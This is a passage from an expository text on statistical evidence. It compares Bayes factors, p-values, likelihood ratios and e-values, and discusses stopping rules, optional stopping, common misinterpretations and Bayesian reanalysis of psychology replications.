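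Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee (2025), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance*, call the conversion of Bayes factors to sigma values invalid and say that the paper it comes from never recommended it. In one of their examples, the conversion gives 3.67 sigma, a p-value of about 0.00024, but the posterior probability of the null model is 0.0044, about 18 times larger. Kipping and Benneke (2025; the Benneke cited above) advise astronomers to report the Bayes factor without converting it.

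Their main example is the planet K2-18 b. In April 2025 a team announced signs that its atmosphere contains at least one of two sulphur compounds that living things produce on Earth. The team's Bayes factors ranged from 17.5 to 68, and the lowest converts to 2.9 sigma. The team called this "3-σ significance" in the paper's abstract, and a university press release explained it as a 0.3% probability that the observations had occurred by chance. With even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 17.5 gives the null hypothesis a posterior probability of 5.4%.

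Kipping and Benneke also say that the converted figure is a maximum, so the team should have written "less than 3 sigma". They seem to have the inequality backwards. The formula gives the largest Bayes factor that a given p-value allows, so a Bayes factor of 17.5 requires a p-value of 0.0038 or less, which means *at least* 2.9 sigma. Benneke and Seager wrote "at least" in 2013, and they were right under the formula's assumptions. Ong and colleagues likewise convert their dark energy Bayes factor of 28 into 3.07 sigma and call this an upper bound, but the DESI team's direct test of those data gave 4.2 sigma.

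The conversion is harmful because someone who sees "3 sigma" thinks of a 0.3% chance of error, and the Bayes factor behind it doesn't support a claim that strong. Kipping and Benneke list four other conversions, including one that treats 1/(B + 1), the posterior probability of the null from even odds, as a p-value. For a Bayes factor of 17.5, the five methods give results from 1.6 to 2.9 sigma. None of them can recover the actual p-value, because doing so requires the sample size and the prior, which can't be determined from the Bayes factor alone.

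## Stopping rules and error rates

Suppose a coin lands heads nine times and tails three times, and the last toss is a tail. This sequence could come from an experimenter who planned exactly 12 tosses or from one who planned to stop at the third tail. The one-sided p-value for a fair coin is 0.073 under the first plan and 0.033 under the second, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. The Bayes factor for a uniform prior on θ, the chance of heads, against the fair coin is 1.43 under either plan.

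### Nine heads and three tails

With 12 planned tosses, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives nine or more heads:

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4096 = 0.073

Under the other plan, a result is more extreme if the third tail takes longer to arrive. The p-value is the probability that it takes at least 12 tosses, which means that the first 11 contain at most two tails:

(1 + 11 + 55)/2048 = 0.033

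Results *more* extreme than the observed one have the same probability under both plans, 0.019, because in each case they require fewer than three tails in the first 12 tosses. The p-values differ because the plans differ in what counts as the observed result. Nine heads and three tails can fall in 220 different orders, and an experimenter who planned 12 tosses treats them all as the same result. An experimenter waiting for the third tail counts only the 55 orders that end in a tail, because in the other 165 the experiment would have stopped earlier. The observed result therefore has a probability of 0.054 under the 12-toss plan and 0.013 under the third-tail plan.

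For any θ, the probability of the result is 220 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3 under the 12-toss plan and 55 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3 under the third-tail plan. The 220 or the 55 multiplies both marginal likelihoods, so it cancels out of the Bayes factor. The same is true of any stopping rule that depends only on the tosses so far, because it contributes a factor that is the same for every θ. If the experimenter stopped for lunch, the Bayes factor is still 1.43, but nobody can calculate the p-value without guessing what the experimenter would have done if the tosses had gone differently.

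### The likelihood principle

According to the likelihood principle, two results carry the same evidence about a parameter if their likelihoods are proportional, as they are here. Likelihoodists, who measure evidence by likelihood ratios and avoid priors, treat this principle as foundational. Bayesians whose priors express their own beliefs also accept it. Statisticians in the error-probability tradition reject it because a test's error rates depend on the whole sampling plan. Bayesians who derive their priors from formal rules often violate it because some of those rules take the sampling plan into account.

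In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that the likelihood principle follows from two milder principles. The conditionality principle holds that when a coin flip chooses between two experiments, only the experiment actually run matters. The sufficiency principle holds that once we know the rest of the data, we can ignore any detail whose probability doesn't depend on the parameter. Suppose a coin flip chooses between the 12-toss plan and the third-tail plan, and the result is nine heads and three tails. Because the likelihoods under the two plans are proportional, knowing which plan the flip chose tells us nothing more about θ, so by sufficiency we can ignore it. By conditionality, the flip itself makes no difference either, so the result must carry the same evidence under both plans.

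Birnbaum's proof of the likelihood principle remains controversial, according to Chugg and colleagues, because many frequentists find both premises plausible but the conclusion contradicts their preferred methods. Deborah Mayo argued in 2014 that the proof fails because it uses the combined experiment's probabilities to evaluate the result in one step and those of a single plan in the other. Other writers have defended the proof or offered new ones. Birnbaum later gave up the likelihood principle because he also wanted a measure of evidence to limit the probability of seriously misleading results. That seems the clearest reason to reject the principle, and it doesn't depend on a flaw in the proof.

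The statistician John Pratt argued the opposite with a story that Chugg and colleagues retell. An engineer measures the voltages of some electron tubes, and a statistician calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that their mean is 7. The statistician then notices that the voltmeter reads only up to 10. None of the readings reached 10, but the p-value has to be recalculated because higher readings would have been cut off. The engineer replies that there was a second meter for higher voltages, so the original p-value was right. The next day the engineer discovers that the second meter was broken, and the statistician asks for a new analysis. The engineer objects that the readings would have been the same if the second meter had worked.

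The engineer is right that the broken meter did not affect what anyone learned about these tubes, but it did affect how often the whole procedure would give a misleading answer, which the statistician was trying to control.

### Repeated looks

Stopping rules matter most for p-values when a researcher keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they are significant. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated the effect in 1969. The table assumes normal data, a true null hypothesis and a two-sided test after each of several batches of equal size.

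| Number of looks | Chance that p is below 0.05 at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.32 |

With unlimited looks at the data, the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis at some point approaches 1. As data arrive, z, the distance of the sample mean from zero in standard errors, keeps fluctuating. Its largest fluctuations grow roughly as √(2 ln ln n), where n is the number of measurements, so they eventually pass any fixed cut-off, including 1.96. This expression grows extremely slowly, reaching only 2.3 after a million measurements.

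Error rates vary with the stopping schedule. In *Optional stopping*, Rouder (2014) simulated experiments that ended when p fell below 0.05 or the sample reached 25 observations. When the null hypothesis was true, about 11.5% of the experiments ended in its rejection.

Even one unplanned extension can raise the error rate. In an example from Chugg and colleagues, a trial of 50 patients gives a p-value of 0.1, and the researchers' boss pays for 30 more patients. If the researchers would extend the trial whenever the first p-value fell between 0.05 and 0.10, and then test all 80 patients together at the 5% level, they would reject a true null hypothesis about 5.9% of the time. The same error rate applies even to a trial that ends at 50 patients, as long as the boss would have paid for more after a different result, and the researchers may have no way of knowing whether that is so.

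Researchers can correct for repeated looks if they follow, or at least have, a plan for them. With five equally spaced looks, for example, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each one keeps the overall rate of false rejections at 5%.

### A limit on misleading Bayes factors

A Bayes factor can also mislead, but when the null hypothesis is simple there is a limit on how often it can do so, however many times the researcher looks. Suppose that H0 is true and consider the average value of BF10 over all possible data y:

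Σ P(y | H0) × [P(y | H1) / P(y | H0)] = Σ P(y | H1) = 1

For example, after five tosses of a fair coin, the Bayes factor for a two-headed coin is 32 with probability 1/32 and otherwise zero, so its average is 1. (The average can fall below 1 if H1 allows data that H0 makes impossible.)

Large Bayes factors against a true null hypothesis must therefore be rare. To extend this to repeated looks, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each toss at fair-coin odds, so money placed on the correct side doubles. Before each toss, the gambler divides all the money between heads and tails in proportion to their probabilities predicted under H1. With the uniform prior and the earlier sequence of heads, heads, tails, the gambler has $1 after the first toss, $1.33 after the second, and $0.67 after the third. These amounts are the Bayes factors after each toss.

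If the coin is fair, the game is fair, and no quitting rule can leave the gambler with more than one dollar on average. Suppose the gambler plans to quit at k dollars and reaches that amount with probability q. The gambler can't have less than zero dollars, so the average outcome is at least q × k. This average can't exceed 1, so q is at most 1/k. Therefore, when H0 is true, the probability that BF10 *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the experiment never ends.

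This is Ville's inequality. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) traces it to the 1939 thesis of the mathematician Jean Ville, who tested probabilities by betting against them, and uses it to connect Bayes factors with p-values. If a gambler's money grows from $1 to a peak of $40 and then falls to $5, quoting the peak exaggerates the evidence. But 1 divided by the peak, or 0.025, is a valid p-value, because Ville's inequality limits how often the peak can be that high.

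The protection makes H0 harder to reject. Someone who rejects H0 only when BF10 reaches 20 could not do so after 61 heads in 100 tosses, because no prior gives those data a Bayes factor above 11.5. An ordinary test at the 5% level would reject H0, since the two-sided p-value is 0.035.

### Rouder's case for optional stopping

Early Bayesians considered stopping rules harmless, and in 1963 Edwards, Lindman and Savage called them "irrelevant to data interpretation". Fifty years later, two groups of psychologists challenged this with simulations. They found that optional stopping, which means checking the data and stopping at a convenient moment, changes how often researchers get large Bayes factors.

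Rouder replies that the right test is instead to collect many simulated experiments with the same Bayes factor and check that the numbers from the two hypotheses are in that ratio. Rouder simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, each with ten observations. In one narrow range of Bayes factors, about 3.5 to 1 in favour of the null, 3,072 experiments had no effect and 858 had an effect, a ratio of 3.6.

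Rouder then let each experiment continue until the Bayes factor reached 10 to 1 in either direction or the sample size reached 25. The results bunched around 10 to 1, but the counts in each group still matched the Bayes factor. They also matched when effect sizes varied across experiments according to a normal prior, and when experiments stopped because of their p-values.

Any sequence of data with a BF10 of 10 is ten times as probable under H1 as under H0, whatever led the researcher to stop there. The total probability of all sequences that end with a BF10 of 10 is therefore also ten times as high under H1. Rouder concludes that researchers should consider optional stopping, since it lets them collect less data when results are clear and more when they are ambiguous.

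But this calibration assumes that the data come from one of the two hypotheses. Rouder also considers an effect that is exactly zero while the hypotheses are +0.2 and −0.2. In his example, a researcher stops only when the Bayes factor favours +0.2 by 10 to 1, or at 80 observations. This researcher is about twice as likely to finish with 10 to 1 for +0.2 as for −0.2. With unlimited data, the researcher can always reach the desired result. Ville's inequality doesn't prevent this, because neither hypothesis is true.

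Rouder answers that such badly wrong hypotheses make the odds useless anyway. That is fair for this example, but the problem can also arise when researchers compare models they know to be approximations, as they often do. If two such models forecast about equally well on average, the difference in their total log scores drifts up and down, and optional stopping lets a researcher report it at a favourable moment.

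### When the prior is not a belief

A second objection concerns the averaging in Rouder's simulations. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept that Bayes factors stay calibrated when each simulated effect comes from the prior, but they ask what happens when the true effect has one fixed size, as it does in a real experiment.

In the normal example with ten measurements and a prior standard deviation of 1, we can simulate equal numbers of experiments with a true mean of 1 and a true mean of zero. Among those with a BF10 of 10, experiments with a true mean of 1 are about 22 times as common as those with a true mean of zero. If we use a true mean of 0.3 instead of 1, the ratio is only 4.5. The Bayes factor of 10 is correct as an average over the prior, but it overstates the evidence when effects are small and understates it when they are large.

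De Heide and Grünwald ran simulations of this kind for the default Bayesian t-test, which gives the effect a Cauchy prior. With a fixed effect of 0.3 standard deviations and a fixed sample size, the Bayes factors were somewhat miscalibrated. When they allowed stopping at 10 to 1, the miscalibration became much worse, and Bayes factors from experiments that stopped early substantially overstated the evidence.

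A Bayesian could answer that nobody knows the true effect, so the average over the prior is the right one. De Heide and Grünwald agree if the prior expresses what the researcher believes, but they doubt that default priors do. In one of their examples, a researcher tests a new fertiliser on a type of corn that grows to an average of two metres. The standard Cauchy prior gives a probability of more than 1 in 20 that the fertiliser adds six metres or more.

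De Heide and Grünwald propose betting as a check on belief. For a coin, the Jeffreys prior makes a θ within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about ten times as probable as a θ between 0.49 and 0.51. Anyone who believed this should accept a bet that pays 11 cents in the extreme case and loses a dollar in the middle one. They asked several Bayesians who use the prior for testing, and most declined.

### Priors that depend on the design

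The prior that Jeffreys's rule gives for the coin depends on the stopping rule. Under the 12-toss plan, the prior is proper, and BF10 is 1.08 for nine heads and three tails. Under the third-tail plan, the prior has infinite total weight, so the Bayes factor is undefined. Bayes factors are therefore independent of the stopping rule only if the prior is too, as the uniform prior is.

The default prior for regression depends on the design in another way. De Heide and Grünwald imagine an experiment with 20 pots of wheat, each with a different dose of fertiliser. The width of the prior on the fertiliser's effect depends on the doses in the whole experiment. If a researcher instead plans to use 40 pots but looks at the results after 23, it is unclear whether the prior should be based on 23 pots or 40, and the choice affects the Bayes factor. If more pots became available later, the prior would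 have to change again.

The table summarises how four default Bayes factors behave under optional stopping. The last column shows whether the 1/k limit on false rejections still holds.

| Default test | Calibrated on average over the prior | Calibrated for each effect size | Keeps the 1/k limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two means (t-test) | yes | no | yes |
| Several means (analysis of variance) | yes | no | yes |
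| Regression | undefined | no | yes |
| Two proportions (contingency table) | undefined | no | no |

Optional stopping can control error rates well for some default tests. De Heide and Grünwald cite simulations of the t-test by Schönbrodt and colleagues, in which sampling started with 20 observations and continued until the Bayes factor favored either hypothesis by 7 to 1. If the true effect was at least 0.3 standard deviations, this procedure missed it less than 4% of the time and needed considerably fewer observations on average than a standard t-test. De Heide and Grünwald warn against assuming the same for other tests.

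### Composite null hypotheses

The 1/k limit can fail when we compare two proportions because the null hypothesis that they are equal is composite. Suppose we toss two coins once each. Under H0, the coins have the same probability of heads, θ, with a uniform prior. Under H1, each coin has its own θ, with independent uniform priors.

| Result | Probability under H0 | Probability under H1 | BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|
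| Both heads | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| Both tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| One of each | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

If we average over H0's prior on θ, the expected BF10 is 1, as before. But a real pair of coins has one particular θ. If both coins are fair, they give different results half the time, and the expected BF10 is 1.125, so the gambler has an advantage even though the null hypothesis is true. If both coins always land heads, the expected BF10 is 0.75.

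The gambler's advantage increases with more tosses. For two fair coins, the expected BF10 is about 1.6 after ten tosses of each and 1.9 after 100, and it approaches 2. The argument behind the 1/k limit then shows only that the probability of a BF10 of 20 after 100 tosses of each coin is below about 9%, rather than below 5%. The actual probability may be much lower. A badly chosen prior under H0 can inflate the Bayes factor even more. If that prior put nearly all its weight close to 0.5 and both coins had a θ of 0.9, the Bayes factor could become very large before there were enough data to outweigh the prior.

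The t-test avoids this problem even though its null hypothesis is also composite (the mean is zero and the standard deviation σ is unknown). Its standard prior on σ is proportional to 1/σ, and the resulting Bayes factor doesn't change if we multiply every measurement by the same number. When the mean is zero, the Bayes factor therefore has the same distribution whatever σ is, so the null hypothesis behaves like a simple one.

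### E-values

Some statisticians define evidence by the gambler's guarantee. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under *every* distribution the null hypothesis allows. We can think of it as the payoff from a one-dollar bet that would not make money on average if the null hypothesis were true. An e-value of 30 means the bet turned one dollar into 30, which is evidence against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of an e-value of at least k is at most 1/k.

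Every Bayes factor against a simple null hypothesis is an e-value, whatever prior H1 uses. The default Bayes factor for the t-test is also an e-value, although its null hypothesis is composite, but most other Bayes factors with composite null hypotheses are not. According to Chugg and colleagues, under mild conditions a researcher can choose any prior on H1, but only one prior on H0 will then make the Bayes factor an e-value.

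An e-value can use an alternative that nobody believes. Chugg and colleagues give the example of testing whether a string of zeros and ones is random by compressing it with a program such as zip. If the compressed file is 20 bits shorter than the original, the e-value is 2^20, or about a million. That is overwhelming evidence against fair coin tosses, but nobody would conclude that the string was drawn from the distribution that zip implies.

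E-values from independent studies can be multiplied, even if the first result influenced the decision to run the second study. The researchers with the optimistic boss could not do this with their p-values. If the trial of 50 patients had given an e-value of 4 and the 30 extra patients an e-value of 6, the combined e-value would be 24.

Checking a single study repeatedly requires an e-process, whose value when the study stops is an e-value under any stopping rule. A separate e-value for each possible sample size isn't enough, because a researcher could stop whenever the current one is large. Likelihood ratios between two simple hypotheses are e-processes, and so are Bayes factors against a simple null when the prior on H1 is fixed in advance.

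The inverse of an e-value is always a valid p-value, but turning a p-value into an e-value loses a lot. One permitted conversion is 1/(2√p), which gives 2.2 for p = 0.05 and 2.7 for the 0.035 from 61 heads. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger used the same family of curves for their limit of 2.46 at p = 0.05. Their limit is slightly higher because it uses the best curve for the observed p-value, whereas an e-value requires choosing the curve in advance.

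E-values also have two weaknesses as a measure of evidence. A small e-value doesn't necessarily support the null hypothesis, because the analyst may have bet poorly. An analyst who keeps the dollar instead of betting it gets an e-value of 1 whatever the data. Two analysts can also get different e-values from the same data by betting differently, much as two Bayesians can choose different priors.

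### Twenty-one criteria

Chugg and colleagues collected 21 properties that different schools of statistics have wanted in a measure of evidence, and assessed p-values, likelihood ratios, Bayes factors and e-values against each. The table shows eight. "Personal" priors express the analyst's beliefs, while "rule-based" priors come from a formal rule. "Some" means that at least one e-value or e-process has the property but not all do.

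| Property | P-value | Likelihood ratio, simple hypotheses | Bayes factor, personal prior | Bayes factor, rule-based prior | E-value or e-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can count against a single hypothesis | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Limits long-run errors | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Handles composite hypotheses | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Means the same at any sample size | no | yes | yes | partly | yes |
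| Favours the true hypothesis as data grow | no | yes | yes | yes | some |
| Is the same for every analyst | partly | yes | no | yes | partly |
| Is unaffected by the reason for stopping | no | yes | yes | no | some |
| Never counts more against a broad hypothesis than a narrower one inside it | no | no | no | no | some |

P-values fail 12 of the 21 criteria, mostly those involving sample size, stopping rules and data that did not occur. Likelihood ratios fail five, as do Bayes factors with personal priors. Both need a second hypothesis, and neither can generally combine results from sources that may depend on each other in unknown ways. Bayes factors with rule-based priors fail more than five because their priors can change with the study design.

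Chugg and colleagues warn against treating the list as a scorecard, and the totals do depend on which criteria it includes. Several criteria about stopping and continuing overlap, so a p-value fails several of them for nearly the same reason. A Bayes factor gets "no" for long-run errors because the limit on them doesn't hold in general, although it does hold for every simple null hypothesis. Chugg and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the theory of e-values, also note that no single e-value has all 21 properties, so a researcher has to choose one and may have to give up one desirable property to get another.

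### Severe tests

Mayo argues that evidence depends on more than the hypotheses and the observed data. She counts data as good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed an error in the claim if there was one. For example, passing an exam that everybody passes is weak evidence of a student's knowledge, even if the answers look good.

For 61 heads in 100 planned tosses, the severity with which the claim "θ is above 0.55" passes is the probability of getting fewer than 61 heads if θ is 0.55. The table compares this severity with the posterior probability of the same claim under a uniform prior.

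| Claim | Severity | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| θ is above 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| θ is above 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| θ is above 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| θ is above 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The data are good evidence that the coin favours heads but poor evidence that θ is above 0.6. This analysis avoids the common mistake of treating a significant p-value as support for an effect of any size.

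The two columns nearly agree because the experimenter planned 100 tosses. If the experimenter had instead kept tossing until the one-sided p-value fell below 0.025, even a fair coin would eventually have reached that point. The claim "this coin favours heads" would then have passed a test that it could not fail, and its severity would be close to zero. Mayo concludes that the likelihood principle must be wrong, because it treats the stopping rule as irrelevant when the stopping rule is what makes the result worthless.

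Bayesians reply that the data already contain what matters. An experimenter who waits a long time for significance ends up with a large sample and a tiny effect. If p reaches 0.05 only after 10,000 measurements, the Bayes factor in the earlier normal example favours the null by 14.7 to 1, and calculating it requires no information about the stopping rule. Rouder adds that a researcher knows the data but not the truth, so should ask what these data imply rather than what a procedure would do under some hypothetical truth.

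Mayo's side has a good answer to this. If someone keeps tossing a fair coin, the posterior probability that θ is above 0.5 under the uniform prior will also reach 0.975 at some point. A Bayesian who plans to stop when it does is certain to end up very confident of a bias that doesn't exist.

Bayesians can respond that the uniform prior gives zero probability to an exactly fair coin. Someone who thinks the coin might be fair should give that hypothesis its own share of the prior, as Jeffreys did. If that share is one half and the coin is fair, the posterior probability that it is biased has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever reaching 95%. This protects only people who identified in advance which hypothesis needed its own share. De Heide and Grünwald's simulations suggest that mistakes like leaving it out of the prior do more harm under optional stopping than with a fixed sample size.

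## From a Bayes factor to a belief, and common misreadings

If BF10 is 10, the data were ten times as probable under H1 as under H0. H1 is now ten times as probable as H0 only if the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, but many people draw that conclusion from the Bayes factor alone. Suppose the prior odds of H1 were 1 to 1,000. The posterior odds are then 10 to 1,000, or 1 to 100. The data have raised the probability of H1 from about 0.1% to about 1% (1/101), so H1 is still very probably false.

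On the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Wagenmakers, Etz and colleagues call this the most common misinterpretation of Bayes' rule. The error is easy to spot when the data are irrelevant. A student's video game scores are equally probable whether the 1969 Moon landing was real or fake, so the Bayes factor is 1, but nobody would conclude that a fake landing is as probable as a real one.

The mistake is more tempting when the data look impressive. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported an experiment in which 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid an erotic picture. A computer chose the position at random, yet the students were right 53.1% of the time (p = 0.01). The Bayes factor for precognition is about 2 with a default prior and about 11 with a prior favoring a small to medium positive effect. With the larger factor, someone who gave precognition one chance in a million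 should now give it about 11 in a million. Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, quotes a view that the prior odds against such abilities could reasonably be millions or billions to one, so even a Bayes factor of 330 would hardly matter.

Karl Popper described the same situation in 1959, using a die. Before the throw, "not six" is five times as probable as "six". If we then learn that the number is even, the probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3. The Bayes factor is 5 to 2 in favour of "six", but "not six" is still twice as probable. Popper concluded that the degree to which data support a hypothesis can't be a probability. Wagenmakers, Etz and colleagues agree, because they think the Bayes factor measures support.

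### One breath test, two mistakes

Another example from the blog illustrates both this error and the matching error about p-values. A breathalyser detects every drunk driver but also gives a positive result for 5% of sober ones. One driver in a thousand is drunk. The police stop a driver at random, and the test is positive.

Let H0 be that the driver is sober. The p-value is 0.05, because that is the probability of a positive result for a sober driver and no result is more extreme. The Bayes factor for drunkenness is 1/0.05, or 20. Someone who mistakes the p-value for the probability of H0 will think the driver is 95% likely to be drunk. Mistaking the Bayes factor for the posterior odds leads to nearly the same conclusion, since odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 95%.

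The correct probability is 2%. Among 100,000 drivers, the test would be positive for all 100 drunk drivers and for 4,995 of the 99,900 sober ones.

Someone who has the Bayes factor needs only the prior odds to correct the mistake, while someone who has the p-value also needs to know how often drunk drivers test positive. If the breathalyser detected only half of them, the p-value would still be 0.05, but the Bayes factor would be 10.

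### The p-value as the probability of the null

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a 2016 guide by Greenland and colleagues, lists this error first among its misinterpretations. The error is to think that a p-value of 0.01 means the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, and that a p-value of 0.40 means it has a 40% chance. The calculation assumes that the null is true, so the p-value can't be the probability that it is. For the 61 heads, p is 0.035, but someone who began with even odds between a fair coin and the uniform prior would give the fair coin a probability of 0.42.

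A common variant treats p as the probability that chance alone produced the data. Wasserstein and Lazar reject this in the same principle of the ASA's statement and for the same reason, since "chance alone" is usually another name for the null hypothesis. The press release about the planet K2-18 b made this mistake with its figure of 0.3%.

Experts make these mistakes too. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies published between 1963 and 2024, with more than 15,000 participants in total. They found widespread misunderstanding in every group, including researchers, statisticians and teachers of research methods. Common errors included taking p for the probability of a hypothesis and taking 1 − p for the probability that a repeat of the study would succeed. The review gives no overall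 error rate because the studies used different questions and different groups of people. Some of the surveys also had unclear questions or a wrong answer marked as correct.

### Verbal scales

Few people have a feel for the size of a Bayes factor, so statisticians have attached verbal labels to ranges of values. The table shows Kass and Raftery's scale next to their version of Jeffreys's scale, which merges two of his categories.

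| Jeffreys's label | BF10 | Kass and Raftery's label | BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3.2 | Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3 |
| Substantial | 3.2 to 10 | Positive | 3 to 20 |
| Strong | 10 to 100 | Strong | 20 to 150 |
| Decisive | above 100 | Very strong | above 150 |

Jeffreys's cut-offs are steps on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which is why the first is 3.2, the square root of 10. Kass and Raftery used twice the natural logarithm, the usual scale for likelihood ratio tests, then rounded the limits and required 20 instead of 10 for strong evidence. A Bayes factor of 15 is therefore strong on Jeffreys's scale but only positive on theirs. They justified their categories only by saying that these seemed appropriate in their experience.

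Neither scale can indicate how probable a hypothesis is, because that depends on the prior odds.

| BF10 | Probability of H1 from even prior odds | From prior odds of 1 to 10 | From prior odds of 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 23% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 91% | 50% | 1% |
| 20 | 95% | 67% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 9% |
| 150 | 99.3% | 94% | 13% |

A Bayes factor of 100, Jeffreys's threshold for decisive evidence, can thus leave H1 with a probability of 9%. Kass and Raftery describe the categories as rough statements about standards of evidence in science, and they accept that other settings may need other standards. They cite Evett, who argued in 1991 that forensic evidence alone should be conclusive in a criminal trial only if the posterior odds of guilt are at least 1,000, and they contrast this with Jeffreys's 100.

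Evett's threshold applies to the posterior odds, so the Bayes factor needed to reach it depends on the prior odds. For the suspect picked at random from 100,000 people in the earlier example, the Bayes factor would have to be about 100 million. With only ten equally likely suspects, 9,000 would be enough.

*Diagnosing the Misuse of the Bayes Factor in Applied Research* (Tendeiro et al., 2024) advises researchers always to report the Bayes factor's numerical value, because a word such as "moderate" can mean different things in different fields. This seems right. The labels are useful as a shared vocabulary, but a reader needs the number to calculate posterior odds from prior odds.

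### What researchers expect of a Bayes factor

Advocates of Bayesian methods often argue that people misread p-values because they want the probability of a hypothesis, which Bayes' theorem can provide. A Bayes factor isn't that probability either, so people could misread it for the same reason. Wong, Kiers and Tendeiro (2022) tested this with a survey in *On the Potential Mismatch Between the Function of the Bayes Factor*.

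Of 579 invited researchers who had written about Bayes factors or used them, 108 completed a survey. They read about an imaginary trial of three drugs, in which BF10 was 2 for drug A, 20 for drug B and 0.1 for drug C. They then judged 11 statements as true or false, or answered "don't know". One statement was that an effect is 20 times more probable than no effect for drug B. This doesn't follow from the Bayes factor, because the description included no prior odds.

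| Respondents | True | False | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 psychology researchers | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| 57 experts in methods or statistics | 23 | 25 | 9 |
| 16 researchers in other fields | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Nearly two-thirds of the psychologists and 40% of the experts accepted the statement. Some may have assumed equal prior odds, which would make it true. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that equal odds also need justification, since they give a drug effect of exactly zero the same probability as all other effects together.

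That excuse doesn't apply to another error. A BF10 of 20 means that the data were 20 times more probable under H1, but 28 of the 108 respondents called that statement false.

Other items are less convincing as tests of understanding. One statement said that there was evidence for the null in the drug C trial. Wong and colleagues counted agreement as an error because the statement didn't mention the alternative, yet all but 13 respondents agreed. Many of them probably took the comparison for granted, as Wong and colleagues partly concede, and the trial's BF10 of 0.1 does favour the null over the alternative by 10 to 1. The response rate was also low, and experts who know Bayes factors well may have been keener to take part. If so, the survey understates how common the errors are.

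### Misuse in published papers

Wong and colleagues also examined 73 psychology papers that used Bayes factors to test a null hypothesis. Tendeiro et al. extended the sample to 167 articles and revised the list of questionable practices. They found at least one such practice in 149 articles (89%) and at least two in 104. The table shows some of these practices.

| Practice | Articles, out of 167 |
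|---|---|
| Presenting evidence for one hypothesis without mentioning the other | 104 (62%) |
| Declaring that an effect exists, or doesn't, on the basis of the Bayes factor | 59 (35%) |
| Not stating the prior on the parameters | 50 (30%) |
| Interpreting the Bayes factor as posterior odds | 34 (20%) |
| Defining the Bayes factor as posterior odds | 22 (13%) |
| Treating the Bayes factor as a measure of effect size | 7 (4%) |
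| Treating an inconclusive Bayes factor as evidence of no effect | 6 (4%) |

The figure of 89% makes the situation sound worse than it is, because the most common practice is often just shorthand, and some of the articles that used it described the comparison properly elsewhere. Confusing the Bayes factor with posterior odds is more serious. Forty-seven articles (28%) did this at least once, including nine that did it both when defining the Bayes factor and when interpreting it. A missing prior is also serious, because readers don't know which hypothesis the null was tested against.

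The counts depend on the graders' judgement too. Wong et al. reported that 16 of their 73 papers drew conclusions from an inconclusive Bayes factor. Tendeiro et al. examined a larger sample that included those 73 papers, and found only six articles that treated an inconclusive Bayes factor as evidence of no effect. Both samples came from database searches for particular phrases, so the percentages may not hold for psychology as a whole.

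Few articles treated the Bayes factor as an effect size, but words like "strong evidence" make this an easy mistake. Wong and colleagues show that a default test gives the same BF01 of 4 for an effect of 0.14 standard deviations in 34 people and an effect half that size in 738 people. The data favour the null in the small study mainly because the estimate is so uncertain, and in the large study mainly because the effect is so small.

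Tendeiro et al. suggest several causes of these misreadings, though they admit they have no direct evidence for them. Researchers may assume even prior odds without saying so. Introductions to Bayesian statistics may also mislead them by criticizing p-values for being probabilities of data given a hypothesis, even though a Bayes factor is a ratio of two such probabilities. Other habits probably come from significance testing, where researchers can ignore the alternative hypothesis and usually end by announcing a decision.

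### The Reproducibility Project

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published its attempts to replicate 100 studies from leading journals. It judged fewer than half of the replications successful. Newspapers took this as a verdict on psychology, while some psychologists replied that unnoticed differences from the original studies might explain the failures.

Etz and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project*, calculated Bayes factors for 72 of the original studies and their replications, leaving out studies whose statistical tests didn't suit their method. H0 was an effect of exactly zero, and H1 gave the effect a unit-information prior. They counted a Bayes factor of 10 or more as strong evidence.

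Etz and Vandekerckhove also corrected the original results for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish mainly significant findings. Suppose a journal publishes only significant findings. A study of a true null hypothesis produces a significant result only 5% of the time, but every such study the journal publishes is significant, so a significant result there is weaker evidence than it appears. If H1 specified a single effect size that produced significant results half the time, the correction would reduce a Bayes factor of 20 to 2. Since nobody knows how strong the bias was, they averaged over four models of it, ranging from no bias to a complete ban on non-significant results. The replications needed no correction, because the project had registered them in advance and reported them all.

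| Results | Strong evidence for an effect | Strong evidence for the null |
|---|---|---|
| Original studies, at face value | 31 of 72 (43%) | 0 |
| Original studies, corrected for publication bias | 19 of 72 (26%) | 0 |
| Replications | 15 of 72 (21%) | 0 |

By comparison, 92% of the original studies had a p-value below 0.05. Many of the effects that failed to replicate therefore never had strong evidence behind them. Of the 19 original studies that had strong evidence after correction, eight had replications that also gave strong evidence for the effect, compared with only seven of the other 53.

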